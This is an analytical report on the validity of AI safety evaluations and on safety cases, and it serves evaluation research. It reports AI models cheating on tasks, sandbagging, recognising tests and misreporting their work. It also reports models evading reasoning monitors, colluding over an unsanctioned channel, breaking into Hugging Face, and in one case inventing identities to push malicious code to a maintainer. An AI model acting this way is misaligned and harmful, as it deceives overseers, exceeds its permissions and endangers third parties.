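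It is also useful to publish the other details of a test. *CT0* (2026) notes that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 series score hacking challenges by the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, which OpenAI estimates from 16 runs. This is a sensible measure of risk, since a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would score 46 per cent. But the cards leave out the limits on tokens and turns, according to *CT0*, so outsiders can't tell whether a run failed because the model lacked the ability or because it ran out of tokens or turns. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing success rates over a range of these limits, along with the rules for feedback and repeated attempts.

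Reporting how much effort went into a test doesn't show that the effort was sufficient, but it helps outsiders judge how much a failure tells them. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If there are no successes, the 3/n rule gives a minimum instead. For example, if a tester spends $3,000 on 300 identical attempts that all fail, the average cost of a success is probably at least $1,000, a third of what the tester spent. That price might deter an amateur but not a criminal group. The minimum holds only for the harness and prices at the time of the test. If tokens became ten times cheaper, it would fall to $100 without any change to the model.

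## Do test results hold outside the test?

A better harness and more attempts make a result more precise, but the test may still measure the wrong thing. A score supports a claim about danger only if the test captures the dangerous ability, the score reflects the model and not a fault in the test, and the model would perform similarly in other settings. Researchers call these conditions construct, internal and external validity.

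### How each kind of validity can fail

Some biology tests ask a model to find errors planted in a published laboratory protocol. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Batalis points out that success on these tests is not direct evidence that the model can help a person troubleshoot a failed experiment. An experiment with a perfect protocol can still fail because the cells were contaminated. This failure of construct validity could matter a great deal, because ProtocolQA, the test that largely decided OpenAI's verdict on o3, is one of these tests. The format of a test can also mislead. Batalis notes that picking the capital of Laos from a list of four cities is different from naming it unaided, and multiple-choice biology tests have the same weakness.

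In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the validity of proxy tasks as one of the assumptions behind every evaluation. They want regulators to require developers to state and justify these assumptions, though they think many cannot currently be justified well.

Internal validity fails when something other than the model's ability affects the score. In a biology exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, teams used the model on demanding research scenarios, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its product and tools, according to the system card extracts in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The low scores therefore reflect both the model's limits and faults in the software around it. Yet 27 of 32 participants thought that, without the model, the task would have been impossible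 in the 16 hours allowed, though there was no control group to check this against.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises testers to choose a way of accessing the model, and a setting, that match the risk they are making claims about. High scores on biology benchmarks led people to expect far more novices to succeed in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial than actually did. Tests of behaviour have the same problem. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's public models through the API, it warned that many findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters.

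### What benchmark designers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark designers support their claims about what their benchmarks measure. A keyword search, followed by an AI model, narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024, to 522. A team of 29 experts read these, kept 445 and answered a detailed set of questions about each.

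| What Bean and colleagues found | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The article defined what the benchmark measured | 78.2% |
| That definition was contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| The benchmark used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| The article gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The article compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| The article used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

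These shares are approximate because two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately. A test can also be invalid even when its article gives evidence of validity, so 53.4 per cent is not the share of tests that are valid. The review covers conference papers, not developers' confidential weapons tests, which could be better or worse. But its findings apply to many of the public benchmarks used in overall capability rankings.

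The last row is especially relevant to rankings. Suppose one model scores 62 per cent on a test of 100 questions and another scores 58. If the questions are a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 18 points, so the order could easily be wrong. With the same scores on 1,000 questions, the interval would still just include zero. Comparing the two models question by question can narrow the interval, but readers can't do that from a table that lists only 62 and 58.

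### Faulty questions make a model look safer

SWE-bench Verified measures how many of 500 real software bugs a model can fix, and checks each fix by running tests. OpenAI audited 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark is flawed. OpenAI also judged that about 30 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, were broken.

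A coding benchmark that rejects correct answers makes models look worse at coding, and the same fault in a dangerous-capability test makes them look safer than they are. If 30 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test rejected every correct answer, a model able to do 80 per cent of the tasks would score 56 per cent. A developer with a threshold of 60 per cent would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability. Comparing the model with human experts who took the same test offers some protection, because the experts would lose marks on the faulty tasks too.

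Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the tests reveal only a limited amount. It still considers Anthropic largely justified in adopting ASL-3 protections as a precaution. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that models often score high on dangerous-capability tests, and developers usually don't explain why those results indicate safety.

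These reviews question what the scores mean but, unlike OpenAI, don't recheck the answers problem by problem. Rodriguez and colleagues came closer when they reanalyzed one task from the novice trial. Developers have good reason not to publish questions about making weapons, but they could let a trusted outside body check a sample in confidence.

### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's rank

Even sound tasks need a rule for what counts as success. In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. They differ in how they treat runs in which the model cheated by getting round a task's rules or checks. Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest. METR considers none of the estimates robust.

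The choice changes the ranking. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which is slightly above Sol's lowest figure and far below its other two.

The simple curve used earlier for time horizons helps show why the gap can be so large. On tasks of equal length, it gives a horizon equal to the task length multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures. Imagine ten runs on 16-hour tasks, of which the model completes four honestly, fails three and cheats on three:

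| Treatment of cheating | Successes and failures | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 4 and 6 | 10.7 hours |
| Leave out | 4 and 3 | 21.3 hours |
| Count as success | 7 and 3 | 37.3 hours |

With fewer honest failures, the last figure would be much higher. But the scoring rule matters little when cheating is rare. When Anthropic improved its detection of cheating and marked three more of Claude Opus 4.6's answers on a web-search benchmark as wrong, the score fell only from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent.

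Treating cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants honest work, but it can mislead people who are judging whether a model is dangerous. A model that gets round a test's controls has shown a skill that might also help it get round a company's, yet this rule would lower its capability rank. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models tried to reach information about the evaluation they were taking, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Scoring those runs only as failed hacking exercises would miss the most important result. Developers should publish the score under each rule and the number of runs that involved cheating.

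### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this by asking models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92.

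That experiment shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that recognition changes their behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI found such an effect later in 2025. They trained o3 to reason about rules against deception, and the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised the tests, and further experiments found that this recognition reduced covert actions. Part of the drop may therefore have occurred because the model recognised that it was being tested.

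A model's written reasoning shows its awareness of being tested only when the model puts that awareness into words. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings. An investigating system reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored from 1 to 10 how far awareness of the test had shaped the model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more meant the evidence linked awareness to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43 per cent of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic's wording leaves the extent of awareness unclear, and that the company says little or nothing about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

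Suppose, as a worst case, that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of audits and never does so when it recognises the test. If it recognises 43 per cent of the audits, it misbehaves in about 1.8 per cent of the rest (1 ÷ 0.57). If it actually recognises 95 per cent, it misbehaves in 20 per cent of the rest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes among the limitations of its own assessment.

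A model can also behave more safely in real use than in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* found that models which often reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that what a model thinks the test is about helps explain the gap. For example, a model might proceed despite a warning because it assumes the test rewards persistence. Evaluators therefore can't assume that tests always make models look safer than they are and adjust every score in the same direction.

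Developers mainly respond by making tests more realistic. Anthropic has revised Petri, its automated auditing tool, so that models recognise fewer of its scenarios as tests. Anthropic also bases some other scenarios on real internal transcripts. Much of the work outside government happens inside the companies. In government, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests that simulate a model working inside an AI company. Tests have to keep getting more realistic because, as OpenAI notes, a new generation of models may easily recognise a test that seemed real to the previous one.

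### Deliberate underperformance

A capability test can still give a valid result when the model recognises it, just as a student who knows she is sitting an exam can still do her best. The result is misleading if the model sandbags, or deliberately does badly. In its report, Anthropic considers this possible on dangerous-capability tests, whether or not a person has told the model to do it. According to Business Standard, Anthropic suggests in the report that a misaligned model might sandbag to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

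Evaluators can look for sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning, comparing its scores across settings, or fine-tuning it on tasks with known answers to see whether its performance jumps. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check for sandbagging or refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, according to the extracts in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. If such a check found no cases, the 3/n rule would put the share of transcripts with detectable sandbagging below about 0.3 per cent, but it would put no limit on sandbagging that leaves no visible sign.

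Anthropic argues that a model would be unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. thezvi expects this to stop being true when models are most dangerous. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the related argument that neither capability tests nor auditing games strongly support claims by Anthropic and METR that their assessments are reliable. In an auditing game, investigators look for a flaw that someone has planted in a model. Finding it is good evidence that a method can find that kind of flaw, but a naturally occurring one might be harder to detect.

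Detection is therefore most convincing when people can follow the model's reasoning. A low score is weaker evidence if the model can do difficult work without writing out its reasoning.

### Single questions and refusal rates

Many claims that one model is safer than another rest on how the models respond to harmful requests rather than on what they can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) describes problems with such tests. Anthropic writes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

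Refusal rates are a common measure of safety, but they can reward bad behaviour. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that a model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal score while failing to direct anyone to help. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often models comply with harmful requests and how often they reject harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99 per cent for safety but gave substantive answers to only 78 to 84 per cent of harmless borderline questions.

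A low refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean harmful answers, because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless to an attacker. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that one agent, DrugAgent, explicitly refused only 8.7 per cent of requests on average, yet attacks on it succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time.

Tests with a single question also miss what happens when a user persists. In Anthropic's example, a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as help for a recently widowed relative. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has an AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and it fails the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) shows that agents using tools over many steps can refuse at first and later behave unsafely. Claude Opus 4.6 initially refused in 76 per cent of the adversarial test runs, and only 8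 per cent of those refusals later gave way to unsafe behaviour. The share of initial refusals that gave way was 47 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60 per cent for Mistral Large 3.

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade these long conversations, which adds another possible source of error. A grader may pass an answer because it includes a warning, even though it contains harmful instructions. Anthropic recommends checking graders against human experts.

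A new public ranking follows part of this advice. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and tests whether refusals survive common attacks. This is a better measure than refusal alone, but a high rank is not direct evidence of what a model could do for an attacker who had removed its refusals.

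### When an imperfect test is still useful

Defenders of current tests don't have to claim that they are accurate. If testers know how often a test is wrong, they can correct for it:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

A test with measured error rates can be more useful than a more accurate test whose error rates are unknown. Suppose a test flags misbehaviour in 4 per cent of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If it catches 60 per cent of real misbehaviour, the true rate is about 5 per cent. But if the catch rate could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 33 per cent down to about 3 per cent.

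Combining tests also helps. *SSP-Bench* compared how fixed refusal tests and a benchmark with newly generated questions ranked the same models. One fixed test had a rank correlation of −0.06 with the newer benchmark, so it was useless for predicting that benchmark's ranking, while the average of all the refusal tests reached 0.73. However, the newer benchmark is also a test and may share the refusal tests' mistakes.

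Checks against real use are more convincing. In OpenAI's study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production, though their behaviour differed between the two. OpenAI also has different models continue the same real conversations, with identifying details removed, so that differences in users and tasks don't distort the comparison. But monitors miss some misbehaviour, and rare failures may take a long time to appear.

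This evidence supports using a test to rank models more than using it to judge them against a threshold. Suppose three models respect warnings in 70, 80 and 90 per cent of test cases, and in 97, 98 and 99 per cent of real ones. The test ranks them correctly but greatly understates how often they respect warnings. Such a test would be enough to compare a model with a reference model, but not to claim that it falls below a fixed threshold. Even the ranking can mislead if testers built their scenarios around one model. Anthropic warns that in its own audits, a model's lower failure rate may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

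Developers can't wait for attacks to show whether their tests of dangerous capabilities were right, but they can compare test scores with performance on legitimate work that uses the same skills. In cybersecurity, a developer could rank its models on a hacking test, have each one search the same real software for vulnerabilities with the owner's permission, and see whether the models that scored higher find more. In biology, it could run trials to see whether novices do better with higher-ranked models than with lower-ranked ones. If a test couldn't predict which models helped most with legitimate work, a developer would have little reason to trust it to predict which would help most with weapons.

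## Are equally capable models equally safe?

Suppose valid tests show that two models are equally capable, and one is acceptable with certain safeguards. A developer can conclude that the other is acceptable with the same safeguards only if the models also behave alike, the safeguards work equally well on both, and similar people use the two models.

Models in the same tier may not be equally capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry: Sol, the company's flagship at the time; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the cheapest. Although OpenAI placed all three in the same tier, it adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities.

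### One model, two sets of safeguards

Capability is easiest to hold fixed when a company offers a single model in two versions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so any difference in risk comes from the safeguards and from who can use each version.

The version with weaker safeguards isn't always riskier. To take invented numbers, suppose people make 1,000 malicious attempts with a public version whose filters stop 99 per cent of them, while vetted customers make five with an unfiltered version. Ten attempts get through on the public version and five on the unfiltered one. If the developer then relaxed its vetting and the five attempts became 200, the unfiltered version would let through 20 times as many as the public version.

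Safeguards can also change while a model is on the market. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of a benchmark of 542 biology prompts written by specialists. Some are hazardous requests that a model should refuse from ordinary users, and others are harmless or borderline questions that it should answer. The results for three models changed after release:

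| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless or borderline prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Rose from 46% to 74% | Held steady |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Stayed near 99% | Rose from 37.3% to 56.7% in a week |
| Grok 4.7 | Fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month | Rose slightly, to nearly 99% |

SecureBio attributes the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to filters that block requests before the model answers, and suspects that Google added or tightened a similar layer. A capability test of the models themselves would not have detected any of the three changes. Yet the share of hazardous prompts that Grok 4.7 did not refuse rose from 11.5 to about 20 per cent. If attackers' requests got past the filters at these rates, and nothing else changed, expected harm would rise by roughly three-quarters.

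Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's safeguards as similar to those on Fable 5.1, so Opus 5.5's results also give a rough idea of how Fable's filters perform. The filters block nearly all hazardous requests, but they also block many legitimate questions. A fixed set of prompts can't measure how well filters resist someone who keeps rewriting a request.

A developer that relies on a comparison with another model has to say when it compared the safeguards. If it had matched its filters to Grok 4.7's in early October, the comparison would have been out of date by November.

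Outsiders may not be able to check whether two equally capable models are equally safe. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general method of getting around its cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. Anyone who used GPT-5.5 as a reference model would have had to take OpenAI's word for how well its safeguards worked.

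### GPT-6.1 Astra and the models on either side of it

Successive models from the same developer are another useful comparison because they share much of their design. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but never released the update. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

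OpenAI's stated reasons were about how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, which a capability tier doesn't measure. But the case is only partial evidence against the third inference, because no capability scores for GPT-6.1 Astra appear to be public. It and GPT-6 Astra may have been about equally capable, but if GPT-6.1 Astra was much more capable, OpenAI might reasonably have held it to a higher standard of behaviour.

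GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are easier to compare. Both are in OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Irregular, an outside tester, found no improvement in cyber ability between them. However, OpenAI calls the newer model one of its two most capable for such work. In biology, OpenAI's own tests showed little progress, while Sequitur Research, another outside tester, found large improvements. The two models are therefore close on some tests, but calling them equal would be too strong.

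They also behaved similarly on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which supports the inference. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests, after finding that its resistance to jailbreaks had weakened. OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work, then released a successor that was worse than GPT-6 Astra on a related measure.

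thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the biology tests and didn't do its best, whether or not it chose to. If that is right, the two models only looked equally capable, and the difference in behaviour helped to hide the difference in ability.

### Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same cyber test

In July 2026, AISI ran one hacking exercise a total of 122 times across seven models. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, and the other five models for the remaining 44. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking.

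In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer, but a human reviewer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

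Comparing 17 actions with 2 exaggerates the difference, because most of them belonged to one agent's sustained effort. The number of runs is a fairer measure. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounted for the other nine:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

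If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally likely to act this way, a split this uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time, assuming the runs were independent. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Several of the nine runs may therefore have had a common cause, so the 2 per cent figure is too low.

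Faulty task instructions may have contributed too. In some runs, they led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. If Mythos 5 had more of those runs than Sol, part of the gap came from the instructions. They can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went beyond the intended task in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

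The other five models took no unauthorised action, but this is also only weak evidence that they are less likely to do so than Sol. Even if each of them did so as often as Sol, about one run in 35, there would be a 28 per cent chance of seeing no unauthorised action in 44 runs.

It's also hard to say how close Mythos 5 and Sol are in capability. OpenAI rated Sol High in cybersecurity, below Critical, but Anthropic has no cyber threshold to compare this with. The test suggests that two frontier models can behave differently in the same conditions, but it can't show how much of the difference would remain if they were equally capable.

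### Does bad behaviour increase with capability?

GPT-6 Astra is clearly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent and Sol 78.5 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The test may understate the gap because Astra reached the maximum score.

Which of the two models looks safer depends on the test. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. AISI found the opposite pattern in a simulation, which TNW reported in September. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. Such an attack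 corrupts software that other people rely on, and the targets in this case were outside the task's scope.

The two results are compatible, because they measure different things. OpenAI counted how often a model overstepped, whereas AISI's figures are for completed attacks, which take both an attempt and the skill to finish:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

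Suppose both models attempted the attack in 30 per cent of runs. If Sol finished 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra finished 97 per cent, their completion rates would be 6.3 and about 29 per cent, close to what AISI found. Astra could also have attempted the attack less often than Sol. If Sol tried in 60 per cent of runs and succeeded about one time in ten, its completion rate would still be 6.3 per cent. These attempt and success rates are invented, but they show how a model that misbehaves less often can still do more damage when it misbehaves.

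In a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. It asks readers to weigh the alignment results alongside the remaining failures, the model's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But Astra also has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there, so a monitor could miss more of its misbehaviour. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40 per cent of Astra's, half as many flags would mean that the two models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors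 comes mostly from tests that instructed it to do so, so detection could drop much less on ordinary work.

### When the weaker model is easier to hijack

Sol is less capable than Astra and also has weaker defences against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads, hoping to take control of it. In OpenAI's tests, Sol resisted 96.23 per cent of these attacks and Astra resisted 99.79 per cent. Sol therefore failed about 18 times as often, at 3.77 per cent compared with 0.21 per cent.

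If each successful hijacking of Astra did five times as much harm as one of its predecessor (an invented figure), Astra would still cause less than a third of its predecessor's expected harm from the same number of attacks. If each hijacking did 30 times as much harm, Astra would be the more dangerous model. A developer must measure both the defences and the damage a hijacked model could do to know which case applies.

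OpenAI also found Astra much harder to jailbreak than Sol, and credits new training methods. This runs against the weak tendency Ren and colleagues found in 2024. But some of that resistance was lost in GPT-6.2 Astra, so resistance seems to depend heavily on how a developer trains each model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated the agents' behavior and reported in August that about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

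OpenAI could have inferred from a high cyber tier that its models might be able to break into a company. But it would have had to examine the set-up and watch the agents in it to learn that the barriers between them could fail, that hundreds of them would work together once they could communicate, and what they would try to get from Hugging Face.

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards its products had at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the same models would have been safer in customers' hands than in the company's own evaluation. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI's own reconstruction, and the safeguards were not tested against the actual attack.

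AISI made a related mistake in its July exercise. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, but it had not built monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. In both cases, the test conditions contributed to the danger along with the models' abilities.

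### Capability as a limit on harm

Defenders of capability tiers can accept all this and still argue that capability limits how bad misbehaviour can be. A model that can't write a working exploit can't use one to break into a company, however hard it tries. AISI's simulation fits this view, since Astra's greater skill may explain most of its higher completion rate. AISI's experience with open internet access fits too, since that access had seemed an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models.

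Capability limits the harm a model can do, and this limit is most useful for judging safety when it is low. Suppose two weak models could each cause at most 1 unit of harm, and two strong ones at most 100. The weak models can differ in risk by at most 1 unit, even if one is well behaved and the other is reckless, while the strong models could differ by nearly 100. Treating equally ranked models as equally safe is therefore a small mistake near the bottom of the ranking but could be a very large one at the top.

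Even a low limit on a model's capability holds only if the tests covered the abilities the model would use. In AISI's exercise, the Mythos 5 agent turned to fake identities and personal pressure, which a test of hacking skill alone would not measure. The agent failed, but AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. If the reviewer had been less careful, the same model might have succeeded.

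## What evidence would justify a release

Alder and Birch are hypothetical models from different companies. Alder is in the lowest capability tier in every domain, and its developer wants to publish its weights. Birch is in the top tier for biology and cyberattacks, and its developer wants to offer it through an online service with filters and monitoring. Depending on evidence that a rank leaves out, the right decision could be to release Birch and hold Alder back, the opposite of a decision based on rank alone.

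### What a safety case contains

A developer can bring that evidence together in a safety case, which justifies deployment only in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Publishing weights and offering a service are different contexts, so a developer that plans to do both with one model has to justify each.

The case starts from a claim, which for Alder might be that publishing the weights will lead to fewer than 0.1 additional serious attacks a year (an invented limit, like all the figures for these two models). The evidence is test results from versions of Alder that testers fine-tuned for the task. The argument connecting the two is that an amateur can't carry out such an attack without a certain skill, the tests measure that skill, and even the fine-tuned versions lack it.

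In a good case, the developer also states in advance which findings would defeat it. A finding can do so by undermining the evidence, even if it doesn't show that Alder is dangerous. If an audit found that the test marked correct answers wrong on a third of its questions, the claim might still be true, but the developer would no longer have good grounds for making it.

Six British industries use this method, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to catastrophic risks from AI. The developer first describes everything it plans to deploy, including other software and the people who review flagged outputs, and lists the outcomes it must prevent. It then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the weights. Finally, it divides the whole system into parts and estimates the risk from each part alone and from the parts acting together.

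In this approach, a case covers a stated period, after which the developer has to renew it. That suits Birch because its developer can withdraw it. Alder's weights will stay in circulation, so its developer needs an argument that holds for as long as anyone might use them.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for safety into four types, and explain them by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond:

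| Argument | What the developer argues | Why the diamond is safe | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause the harm in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant | Capability |
| Control | The model can't cause the harm given the restrictions on it | The robber is in jail | Safeguards, and the ability of users and the model to get past them |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but won't | The robber doesn't steal | Propensity |
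| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the model safe | The head of the security firm vouches for it | The adviser's honesty and judgement |

A low capability tier directly supports only the inability argument. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but expect them to be of little use for very capable systems, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. None of the 16 example arguments they rate gets the highest rating on all three criteria of practicality, strength and usefulness with more powerful AI.

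A safeguard can support different safety arguments depending on whether it is outside the model or trained into it. A filter that blocks requests before they reach Birch is part of a control argument. If Birch itself refuses because of its training, the developer is relying on trustworthiness and needs evidence that the training still works in situations the tests didn't include.

Alder's developer can argue only that Alder lacks the dangerous skills, because users can remove any safeguards. Birch has those skills, so its developer has to argue from control and trustworthiness together.

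### The two cases side by side

The strength ratings in this table are judgements, and they assume that the developer collects the evidence and that it turns out well.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Strength | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alder:** modified versions can't give an amateur enough help | Tests of fine-tuned versions with good tools and large budgets | Strong if the margin is wide, weak if it is narrow | Someone fine-tunes a version past the threshold |
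| **Alder:** the tests covered the important routes to harm | Separate searches by at least two outside teams | Moderate | A new route that needs only abilities Alder has |
| **Alder:** this will still be true in later years | Past gains from better tools and training, and a margin larger than those gains | Weak to moderate | A cheap technique that uses up the margin |
| **Birch:** the filters stop enough attempts | Attacks by skilled outsiders on the exact version for release | Moderate | A general jailbreak |
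| **Birch:** nobody can steal the weights | Security tests by outsiders | Moderate | A theft, or a failed security test |
| **Birch:** the model stays within its permissions | Realistic tests and records of internal use | Weak to moderate | A serious breach, or signs that it behaves well only when it recognises a test |
| **Birch:** staff can detect and stop misuse in time | Drills that measure detection and response times | Moderate to strong | A drill in which the response comes too late |

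Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring a margin like Alder's by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If Alder can't do even a much simpler version, better tools are less likely to make it dangerous. If it can do everything but the last step, the same low tier is much less reassuring.

Birch's case has more parts that can fail, but some of them can compensate for others. If the filters miss 1 per cent of malicious requests and monitoring misses 20 per cent of those, only 0.2 per cent get past both, assuming the two fail independently. But an attacker who disguises a request well enough to get past the filters may get past the monitoring too, and then the share that gets past both could be close to 1 per cent. Alder has no second safeguard if the claim about its abilities turns out to be false.

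### Either model could be the one that should wait

Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year with Alder, nothing stops them, and Alder adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success. They make 1,000 attempts with Birch, its filters let through 0.1 per cent, and Birch adds 5 points. The formula for expected harm puts both models below the limit of 0.1 additional attacks a year. One new finding about either of them can change that:

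| Finding | Alder: additional attacks a year | Birch: additional attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before outside testing | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Outsiders fine-tune Alder on specialist data, and its contribution rises to 0.2 points | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Outsiders find a jailbreak that gets 5 per cent of attempts past Birch's filters | 0.02 | 2.5 |

Given the finding about fine-tuning, Birch can be released but Alder should wait, while the jailbreak reverses those decisions. Birch is the more capable model in every row, so the capability ranking doesn't determine which model should be released.

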